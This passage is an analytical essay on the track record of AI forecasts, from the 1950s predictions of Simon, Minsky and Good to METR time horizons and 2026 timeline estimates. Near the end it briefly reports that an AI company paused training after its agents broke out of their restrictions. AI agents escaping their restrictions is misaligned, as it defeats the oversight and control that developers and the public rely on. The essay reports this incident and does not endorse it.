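| Turing: a program passes with no questions barred | 1952 | 2052 or later | Not due yet | Open | None yet |
| Dostert: translation in important areas of several languages | 1954 | 1957–59 | Good results only on prepared text | Partly, 1977 | 4.6 |
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Level of a club player | 1997 | 4.0 |
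| Simon and Newell: important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | None | 1996, if the Robbins problem counts | 3.9 |
| Simon and Newell: music that critics value | 1957 | 1967 | Experiments | 1997, if a concert audience counts | 4.0 |
| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories as programs | 1957 | 1967 | Few | No | 6.9+ |
| Rosenblatt: machines that see, talk and translate speech | 1958 | None | No deadline | Mostly | Too vague |
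| Simon: machines able to do any work | 1960 | 1980 | Far from it | No | 3.3+ |
| Shannon: a robot close to those of science fiction | 1961 | 1971–76 | Robots struggled with corridors | Unclear | Too vague |
| Good: a machine that designs a better one, and an explosion in science | 1962 | 1978 | None | No | 4.0+ |
| Rosenblatt: mechanical secretary and receptionist | 1963 | 1968 | None | No | 12.6+ |
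| Triple Revolution committee: almost no growth in private jobs | 1964 | "Coming years" | 9 million more by 1969 | No | Too vague |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics: types of job in 1975 | 1966 | 1975 | Close to the projection | 1975 | Not applicable |
| Minsky: AI "substantially solved" | 1967 | 1992–97 | No program could hold a conversation | Disputed | About 2 or more |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 1970 | About 1994 | None | No | 2.3+ |
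| CIRP panel: full automation of complete plants | 1971 | 1985 | Not achieved | Disputed | Too vague |

### Reading the delay factors

Each factor is the number of years a prediction took to come true divided by the number it allowed. Simon and Newell allowed ten years for a computer to become chess champion, and it took forty, a factor of 4. Turing allowed about fifty years for the five-minute game, and it took 75, a factor of 1.5. For predictions that are still unfulfilled, the count runs to 2026, so Simon's 1960 forecast, which allowed twenty years, has a factor of at least 66 ÷ 20, or 3.3.

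A forecast that allowed a long time can have a low factor and still be many years late. The computer chess champion arrived 30 years late and Turing's program 25 years late, but Turing's forecast has a lower factor because he allowed five times as long. Good's 1970 forecast likewise has a lower factor than his 1962 forecast, mainly because it allowed more time.

Some of the dates are debatable. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, objected that IBM had tuned Deep Blue to beat Kasparov, and that the machine would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds for the championship. Using Deep Fritz's 2006 win instead raises the factor for chess to 4.9.

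The date for Turing's game is more secure, because other tests support the experiment in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models also passed as human in a replication with 15-minute conversations. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a repeat of the test in Finland, where researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, or 47 per cent. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 63 per cent, all below Turing's limit of 70 per cent.

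The delay factor averages 3.6 across the five fulfilled predictions that have one, including the doubtful ones. This average understates the error because it leaves out the predictions that are taking longest. Suppose ten forecasters each predict that something will happen within ten years, and the first prediction comes true after 10 years, the second after 20, and so on up to 100. After 30 years only three have come true, with factors of 1, 2 and 3, so the average is 2. Once all ten have come true, the average is 5.5.

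The table gives delay factors for eleven predictions, six of them unfulfilled. If those six all came true tomorrow, the average delay factor would be 4.6. Some may never come true, and a delay factor can't describe that kind of error. Because these are famous predictions rather than a random sample, the average is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

### The first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel named one mistake behind these forecasts the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, describes it as the belief that the earliest programs were on a continuum that ends in AI, so that any improvement counts as progress toward it.

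The fallacy is easiest to see where researchers had simplified a problem by removing what made it hard. The Georgetown computer was never given a word outside its vocabulary, and Rosenblatt's first program only had to tell left from right. Neither success showed much about how hard the full problem would be.

Success on a small problem can be a step in the right direction without showing how much work remains. The chess programs of 1957 searched ahead and scored the positions they reached, as Deep Blue later did. They were a first step towards it, but Simon and Newell were wrong about how far there was to go. Rosenblatt's learning rule was also a step towards today's neural networks, although he had no good way to train the hidden layers.

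Chess players could measure part of that distance with ratings. In 1967, Mac Hack was rated about 700 points below a master. Translation had no comparable scale, and researchers still haven't agreed on one for general intelligence.

### Missing knowledge and slow computers

The first-step fallacy explains why forecasters underestimated how long their goals would take, but not why the goals took so long. Translation was slow in large part because it requires everyday knowledge, such as the size of a playpen. A mechanical secretary would need such knowledge too, for example to realise that a visitor with a suitcase may want a taxi. Programs that play chess or prove theorems in algebra do not need it, but both goals still took about four times as long as Simon and Newell had allowed.

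Slow computers are a better explanation for the delay in chess, since Deep Blue was about 20 million times as fast as Mac Hack. But chess experts still disagreed in 1997 about how much speed had mattered. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credits Deep Blue's victory to brute calculation. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata attribute most of Deep Blue's improvement since its defeat in 1996 to chess knowledge.

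They point out that its speed had only doubled in that year. After pruning, the program still had to consider four or five continuations at each half-move, so doubling the speed let it search less than half a half-move deeper. Grandmasters nevertheless saw a marked change in its play, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of position. Simon had a stake in this conclusion because his 1957 forecast had relied on heuristics. The argument also covers only one year's improvement, so it is little evidence of whether a much slower machine could have reached that level.

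Later programs partly support him. In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed, though its opponents were weaker than Kasparov. Better programming had evidently replaced a lot of computing power. But the phone was about 2,000 times as fast as Mac Hack, so better programming might not have been enough in 1967.

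In other cases, faster hardware arrived long before the predicted machine. Turing was nearly right about how much memory computers would have in 2000, but no program that year could play his imitation game well. Factories have had cheap computers since the 1970s but still employ people to assemble cars. Minsky thought the IBM 704 might just possibly match human intelligence if it had more memory. Muehlhauser cites a comparison in which a Samsung Galaxy S6, a phone released in 2015, is 2.9 million times as fast as the 704, yet the phone did not come close to matching human intelligence.

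### Capability and economic use

Wiener and the Triple Revolution committee were too quick to infer job losses from what machines could do. A refinery could run with very few workers, but a small machine shop had little reason to buy the same equipment. Even where machines did replace people, growing demand created other jobs.

Simon avoided this mistake, but he missed his 1980 deadline because his forecast about capability was wrong. The mistake also doesn't apply to the predictions about chess and mathematics, since a single demonstration was enough to fulfill them.

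More recent forecasters have had similar trouble. Open Philanthropy (2023) found that users of the forecasting website Metaculus underestimated progress on AI tests and slightly overestimated economic indicators, although the second result could be due to chance.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, offers a broader explanation for the field's repeated overconfidence. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes four mistaken assumptions:

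- Narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, which is the first-step fallacy.
- Tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines.
- Words such as "learn" and "understand" mean the same thing for programs as for people.
- Intelligence is all in the brain and does not depend on the body.

The second assumption fits Simon well. He once claimed that "everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level", which is roughly how long a person takes to recognise their mother. On that view, vision was a minor problem that researchers could leave until later. If Moravec's paradox is right, the brain does some of its most difficult work in those 100 milliseconds.

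The third explanation comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics". If a programmer names the main part of a program UNDERSTAND, people may believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood. He thought Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver should have been called the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher, a name that would have led to fewer predictions. But names do not explain the chess prediction, because "chess champion" meant the same for a machine as for a person.

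A 2021 blog post, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, accepts that the first-step fallacy is real but argues that narrow methods can generalize. DeepMind developed its Go program into MuZero, which also learned chess and Atari video games, and the language model GPT-3 could already do many kinds of task. The reviewer objects mainly to the fourth fallacy, arguing that even if thinking depends partly on the body, a machine might need only more computing power to compensate, perhaps 100 times as much on a very generous estimate.

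The reviewer's objection has held up well for language and mathematics. Since 2021, models without bodies have passed Turing's five-minute test and solved Olympiad problems. But more computation may not replace what people learn by handling things. One reader replied to the review that a body lets a learner run experiments, such as pushing a block in two ways and comparing the results. The slow progress of factory robots is consistent with this, though unreliable hardware or a shortage of recorded movements could also explain it.

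The second fallacy is also hard to apply when making a forecast. Mitchell lists translation among the tasks that have proved relatively easy for machines, but in 1966 translation was the field's best-known failure. She also places charades far beyond any AI system of 2021. Forecasters need to know which tasks are hard for machines before anyone has solved them, and people's sense of difficulty is a poor guide.

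### Games, physical work and stated conditions

The predictions with formal goals, such as winning at chess, came true late but completely. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a program can play millions of practice games entirely on a computer. Nobody now disputes that machines play better than people. The predictions about composing music and proving an important theorem are harder to settle because people have to judge the value of the result.

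Physical work has lagged much further behind. In 1997, seventeen years after Simon's deadline for machines that could do any work, he and Munakata wrote that computers still fell far short of people in complex everyday environments. Robots wear out, so they cannot practise a million times as a chess program can.

Forecasts with stated conditions have generally remained more useful. Turing specified the length of the conversation, the kind of interrogator and the success rate, so researchers could test his forecast 75 years later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics stated the unemployment rate it had assumed, so when a recession came, readers could see why its projection of total employment was too high.

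A conditional forecast also can't be proved wrong if its condition is never met. Wiener's two-year forecast for wartime was never tested, so the lack of a refutation isn't evidence of good judgment. Licklider's estimate of "10 or 500" years would fit almost any outcome.

### What people could see at the time

Some of the errors were visible at the time. Bellman objected to Simon and Newell's predictions within months, and in 1960 Bar-Hillel identified the knowledge that machine translation lacked. Muehlhauser quotes Shannon writing in 1963 that first-rate translation would need "some primitive notion" of meaning, and that this next step was formidable.

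The chess forecast was harder to assess. Anyone could calculate that a computer of 1967 would be too slow to examine every line of play, but Simon and Newell expected to find heuristics that would make most of that search unnecessary. No calculation could show that they would fail, so a sceptic could point out only that they had not found such heuristics yet.

Weak criticism also made good criticism easier to dismiss. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem ruled out machine intelligence. The theorem states that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Taube did not explain why human brains would escape a similar limit. Papert mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. In the 1980s Russell Andersson, an engineer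 at Bell Labs, built a robot that could play it.

Muehlhauser tried to imagine what he would have believed in the 1960s. He thinks he might well have shared the hopes of optimists such as Simon and Minsky if he had done fewer than 15 hours of research, mostly by talking to such people. He thinks he would probably have come closer to the sceptics with more than 40 hours, especially after Dreyfus published his report in 1965. He acknowledges that this is a guess made with hindsight, and notes that forecasters had less reason for doubt then, because most of the research showing how badly experts predict the long term came later.

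### How misquotation changes the record

Wrong dates are common but usually matter little. Mitchell's paper dates Simon's "any work" forecast to 1960, but the slides for a lecture on the same subject, *Why AI is harder than we think* (Mitchell, 2022), give 1965. The later date lowers the minimum delay factor from 3.3 to about 3. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Berliner, who had laughed at the chess prediction, remembered it as part of a presidential address in 1956.

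Changing a few words can matter more. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, a short encyclopedia entry, reports Simon's own remark that he was wrong by a factor of four, but words the prediction as beating "a grand master". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament in 1988, so on that wording he was wrong by a factor of only 3.1. If the prediction about a new theorem omits "important", the lattice theory result of 1969 might count, provided that help from a human mathematician is allowed. The factor would then be 1.2.

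Minsky looks more than three times as wrong if he is judged by the *Life* quotation, which he denied, instead of his 1967 textbook. In *Life* he reportedly promised a machine with average human intelligence within 8 years, by 1978. After 56 years, the wait is already 7 times as long as that prediction. The textbook allowed a generation, so the wait is at least about twice as long as it predicted.

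Muehlhauser's selection of quotations also makes Shannon look more consistently cautious than he was. Muehlhauser presents him as one of the cautious forecasters, and Shannon's writings from 1961 and 1963 support that. But Mitchell quotes Shannon as confidently expecting in 1961 that within 10 or 15 years a laboratory would produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame". The phrase is vague, though, and Mitchell goes too far in saying that it echoed Simon's forecast about all work.

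A collection of predictions also leaves out people who made none. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contained nothing about how soon human-level machines would arrive, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to write about timing. Like the 1972 survey, this suggests that the early field was more divided than the famous quotations imply. Still, its boldest members missed the deadlines they actually gave.

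## What the old record can say about today's AI timelines

People who doubt that human-level AI is close often cite predictions by Simon, Good and Minsky. They argue that experts have been wrong about this for seventy years, so today's experts are probably wrong too. A few famous quotations are a poor test of that argument, so several researchers have studied larger collections of forecasts.

### The MIRI collection

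Most of them used a collection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled it for the institute by searching the literature since 1950. They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of 95 AI predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but many fell a similar number of years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else,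 and that readers should treat any AI date as far more uncertain than the forecaster claims.

Armstrong and Sotala had a reason to expect poor forecasts of human-level AI. People develop good judgment at a task when they repeat it often and quickly learn of their mistakes. A forecaster of human-level AI has never seen such a machine arrive and may wait decades to learn the result. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the joke has little support.

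The finding about experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column headed "expert authority", which showed whether a prediction relied on expert judgment instead of, say, a model. Good and Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasters again:

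| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each is small. AGI researchers are the most optimistic, but most of the dates they predicted had not yet arrived, so it was too early to tell whether they were the most accurate.

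### Which predictions get into the record

*Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, explains a separate flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By 2011, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three ten-year ones, two of the twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. The failed predictions have shorter timelines on average than the full set, even though people forecast the same way each time.

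Failed predictions should therefore have shorter time horizons than the full collection. If the horizons are similar, as Armstrong and Sotala found, later forecasters must have made fewer long-range predictions than earlier ones. The similarity is not evidence that recent forecasters are repeating old mistakes.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares old and new predictions using a version of the collection cut to 65 entries, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person. Predictions made before and after 2000 looked a similar number of years ahead, but all six made before 1980 fell below the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability of all six falling below it would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 per cent. The early forecasters in the collection therefore do seem to have been unusually optimistic.

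The early forecasters' colleagues may not have been more optimistic than people surveyed today. In the 1972 survey that Michie published, the median answer was 50 years, later than the 20 to 40 years common in modern surveys. The comparison is rough because Michie apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years. Still, he had more than sixty respondents, ten times as many people as made the six early statements.

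People with exciting forecasts have more reason to publish them. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. AI Impacts (2015) also suspects that people who expect quick progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and estimates that this biases forecasts by decades. Surveying researchers does not remove this second bias, because everyone who answers has already chosen the field.

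Muehlhauser found the collection narrow as well as small. He divided its 65 forecasts into four groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a circle of futurists who met online in the 1990s, 23 from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These numbers add up to 75, so "29" is probably a slip for 19. That would fit Muehlhauser's statement that the first three groups make up about 70 per cent of the total, since their 46 forecasts are 71 per cent of 65 but only 61 per cent of 75.

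Only five forecasts in the collection represent the founders of the field. The collection has just three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, all based on computing power, so researchers did not promise human-level AI continuously for seventy years. Muehlhauser thinks the AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. Companies expected these programs to make money, and few people claimed they would soon match a human mind.

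### Good credentials and bad forecasts

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh repeated the mistaken finding about experts. They also examined five well-known works in detail to assess how believable each would have looked when it appeared, which the statistics could not show. Three of the works gave dates or described the near future of the field.

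The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop did best on that test. Its organisers were leading experts who had built machines and theories that worked, and they broke the problem into sensible parts. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts. Dreyfus had no background in computing and attacked the experts in a hostile tone. A careful reader in 1965 would have trusted the organisers more, but Dreyfus described the next two decades more accurately.

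The third case was Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described the world of 2009. Nine volunteers judged 172 statements from it in random order, allowing two extra years for them to come true. Of their 531 judgments, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues consider this impressive for such specific claims made ten years ahead. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned scored him at 102 out of 108 (94 per cent) and 127 out of 147 (86 per cent). His method of extending the exponential growth of computing power deserves more trust than the scores from those reviews.

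Few of the older forecasts can be scored even this well. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* cites a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. The phrase is so vague that a chess computer might qualify, or no machine might. Most old forecasters also gave no probabilities, so their calibration can't be checked. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is perfectly calibrated if they claimed 50 per cent confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90.

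### Past failure as a calculation

The argument from past failure can be made exact with a formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Let p be the chance that human-level AI arrives in any given year, and suppose we know nothing about p, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaged over those values, the chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1). Given n failures, the chance that m more will follow is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of success within the next m years is what remains:

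m/(n + m + 1)

Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, n is 70. For the next ten years the formula gives 10/81, or about 12 per cent.

The trouble is that for 1956, with no failures yet, the same formula gives a 10/11, or 91 per cent, chance of human-level AI within ten years. This forecast is more optimistic than Simon's because Laplace's rule starts with an even chance of success in the first year.

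Tom Davidson, a researcher then at Open Philanthropy, proposed a remedy in his 2021 report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. He replaced the even chance with a starting chance of 1 in v, and chose v by looking at how often people succeed at comparable goals, such as proving a famous conjecture or inventing a technology that transforms work. After n failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(v + n). Multiplying the chances of failure for m years in a row and subtracting from 1 gives:

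m/(v + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule sets v to 2. Davidson's central choice was 300, which gives a chance of 1 in 370 for the next year and 10/379, or about 2.6 per cent, for the next ten years.

| Chance in the first year | Ten-year chance in 1956 | Ten-year chance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

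Seventy years of failure greatly reduce Laplace's estimate, but only because it began so high. Someone who started at 1 in 300 would have put the chance of no success by now at 81 per cent, so the long wait lowers their ten-year estimate by little more than half a percentage point. Simon's and Minsky's failed predictions are therefore strong evidence against being as confident as they were, but weak evidence against less confident forecasts.

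The answer also depends on what counts as one attempt. Researchers do far more work in a year in the 2020s than they did in a year in the 1950s. If they do as much in the next ten years as in the past seventy, the next decade counts as seventy attempts instead of ten. Laplace's rule then gives 70/141, or about 50 per cent, while starting with a 1 in 300 chance of success on the first attempt gives 70/439, or 16 per cent. Davidson counted research effort and computing power as well as years, and his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8 per cent.

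None of these formulas uses information about what machines can do, so they give the same result for 2026 whether the best program can only tell left from right or can prove new theorems. Davidson offered his numbers as a starting point for someone who had not yet looked at the evidence. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports a comparison suggesting that looking at the evidence helps. Metaculus forecasters scored 1.25 points better than Laplace's rule on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, but only 0.88 points better on the 56 questions about AI. Those questions mostly concerned the near future, so the result is only weak evidence about forecasts for 2040.

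### Recent forecasts that were too slow

The founders of AI expected too much too soon. Researchers in the past decade have often expected progress to be slower than it was, as a survey by Katja Grace shows.

In 2016 Grace asked 352 people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would reach 32 milestones. Alexander checked the forecasts in 2023 and found them remarkably good, with six milestones coming earlier than the median forecast and six later. In 2022 Grace asked a mostly different group the same questions. This time nine milestones came early and none late, and eight of the nine fell outside the range to which the experts had given a 90 per cent probability.

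Some of those nine milestones had already been met when Grace surveyed the experts. They predicted that a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker would arrive in 2027, although one had met that standard in 2019. An unfamiliar question about something already done may have confused them. But ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey, met five other milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

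Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. He cites Platt's law, the observation that forecasts always seem to put human-level AI about 30 years away. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the median expected date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if the experts had only picked a number that sounded right, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates.

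A careful forecaster can keep predicting human-level AI the same number of years away. Someone who believes there is a 2.3 per cent chance of it every year, and never learns anything to change that, can honestly give a median of 30 years in 1990, 2000 and 2010. AI Impacts makes the general point that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time has passed. If a forecaster would have said "thirty years" in any case, we learn nothing about the real date from the forecast, and it gives us no reason to expect AI either sooner or later than thirty years from now.

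Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI reports how 421 people, mostly early in their careers and half of them expecting machines to outdo workers at every task by 2030, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
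| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Even these enthusiasts forecast only about half the actual revenue, partly because they started from an old figure, dated August 2024. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, but flaws in the test may explain this. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had checked 138 of the 500 problems and that at least 59.4 per cent of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that didn't cheat could hardly have scored much above 84 per cent.

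People who expected human-level AI before 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate on these questions, so a year of results did not show which group was right about the longer term. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that the Metaculus users who underestimated progress on tests also expected too many research papers and supercomputers, and that they beat chance only narrowly.

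### Time horizons

Simon and Newell had no measurement that they could extend to a thinking machine. Forecasters now have several, and the most influential comes from METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is roughly:

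1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In the table METR published in January 2026, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the recent figures by up to a fifth. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours that spring.

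In METR's January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one from Britain's AI Security Institute, are closer to four months. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, it would take 3.3 doublings to reach a working month, which is about 160 hours. Models would then handle month-long tasks by about April 2027 if each doubling takes four months, or around the end of 2027 if each takes 196 days.

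METR's time-horizon trend is a far better basis for a forecast than a demonstration with sixty prepared sentences, but it has several weaknesses. METR calls its results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so the trend became hard to measure just as it became most interesting. The horizon is also the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of four hours or less. On a project that needs ten steps in a row, a model with an even chance at each step finishes about once in a thousand attempts, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes.

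Whether the line continues depends on what the remaining progress requires. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which more work and money will supply, from "insight", which needs an idea nobody has had. People forecast grind fairly well and insight badly. Neural networks needed both: faster computers, which arrived on a regular schedule, and backpropagation, whose date nobody could have predicted in 1958. Yann LeCun, whose network read postcodes in 1989, thinks human-level AI still needs an insight and said in September 2026 that language models were not a viable path to it. Forecasters who extend METR's line assume the remaining progress needs mainly grind. The line has held for seven years, which supports their forecasts for the next year or two more than for the next twenty.

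### What has stayed the same

The early programs had almost no customers, while today's models have hundreds of millions of users, and companies pay tens of billions of dollars a year for them. Customers who keep paying are evidence that a product is useful, which no reporter at the Georgetown demonstration could have checked. Investors' money is weaker evidence, because General Motors also spent heavily on automatic factories, and its robots malfunctioned and painted each other.

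The old gap between doing well on a test and doing a job persists. Models now beat the human baseline on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but Epoch AI points out that the test's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. Economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised programmers' activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. McKinsey found that 40 per cent of very large companies were expanding their use of AI agents in 2026, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

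Forecasters still have financial interests. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* that when funding was scarce the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Today the people who know the newest models best work for companies that sell them and need to raise money. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting bodies to be independent of the companies whose future they predict. Independent forecasters would not have the same financial interest, but they would know less about the newest models unless the companies let outsiders examine them before release.

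Sarma and colleagues also note that few long-range forecasts of advanced AI have reached their target dates, so nobody can yet say which methods work. They are somewhat encouraged that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. I. J. Good also revised his dates, but to later ones. The agreement between methods may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the people behind them read the same news and one another's forecasts.

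### The forecasts of 2026

Current forecasts run from 2027 to the next century, largely because they predict different events. The broadest survey is still Grace's, which she repeated in 2023 with thousands of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a smaller panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who takes part, giving more weight to people who have done well. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, has given his own median forecast. OpenAI has announced a target, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave probabilities in May 2026.

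| Source | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Grace's survey, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
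| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First "general" AI | October 2032 |
| Lifland | AGI | About 2031 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Clark | An AI builds its successor without people | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |

The two dates from Grace's survey are 69 years apart, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. In 2016 the same two questions produced 2061 and 2138. The wording that Alexander quotes asks only when such machines "could be built", although Sarma and colleagues say the question about occupations also requires companies to put the machines to work. Most of the gap probably comes from how people react to the words "task" and "occupation", which suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

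Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the first date moved 13 years closer and the second moved 48 years closer. ChatGPT was released in the interval. Estimates that can change this much in a year are very uncertain, whatever their median.

The institute's median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that AGI will exist before 2100, and the median date of 2050 assumes that it will. Someone who holds both views therefore gives AGI a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) of existing by 2050, and an even chance only some years later. The institute says recent test results suggest that its experts are substantially underestimating progress.

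Metaculus gives much earlier dates, but for much easier targets. Its "weakly general" AI must pass a school-leaving exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass a kind of Turing test. Its "general" AI must also answer expert questions, pass programming interviews and assemble a model from instructions. A system could do all this and still be unable to run a hotel kitchen, so Metaculus's 2032 and the survey's 2047 are compatible. But Lifland and the institute's median expert do disagree, since both mean something close to a machine that can do most office work and their dates are about twenty years apart.

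### One forecast examined

Clark's forecast is a good one to compare with the old cases because he gave dates and probabilities, and the first date is close.

Dostert, Rosenblatt and Good all left room to argue about what would count as fulfilling their predictions. Clark's forecast of an AI that builds its successor with "no human involvement" has the same problem. It could mean that the system does all the research and engineering while people buy the chips, approve the budget and set the goal, or, in a harder version, that people do nothing at all. Someone needs to decide which version counts before 2028, because afterwards both sides will choose the one that suits them.

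Clark's evidence is much closer to his target than Rosenblatt's was. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. Writing code is part of building a model, whereas telling left from right was a very small part of translating speech. But people still choose what to build and judge whether it worked. Bar-Hillel warned that the last fifth of a problem can take far longer than the first four-fifths, and the share of code Claude writes doesn't measure how hard the remaining work is.

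Simon separated what machines could do from what companies would have them do, and that distinction could decide whether Clark's forecast comes true. In August and September 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its training after its agents had broken out of their restrictions, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Companies may keep people involved because they are afraid not to. In that case Clark's event would not happen by the end of 2028, and his forecast would look wrong, even if a system capable of it existed. His forecast therefore depends on an unstated condition, that companies will let such a system work without people, whereas Wiener said that his two-year forecast applied to wartime.

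Clark also has an interest in the answer, because Anthropic sells AI and gains from a reputation for being near a breakthrough, although he presented the prospect partly as a danger, which does not obviously help sales. Outsiders can discount his estimate somewhat, but they have seen less of the evidence than he has.

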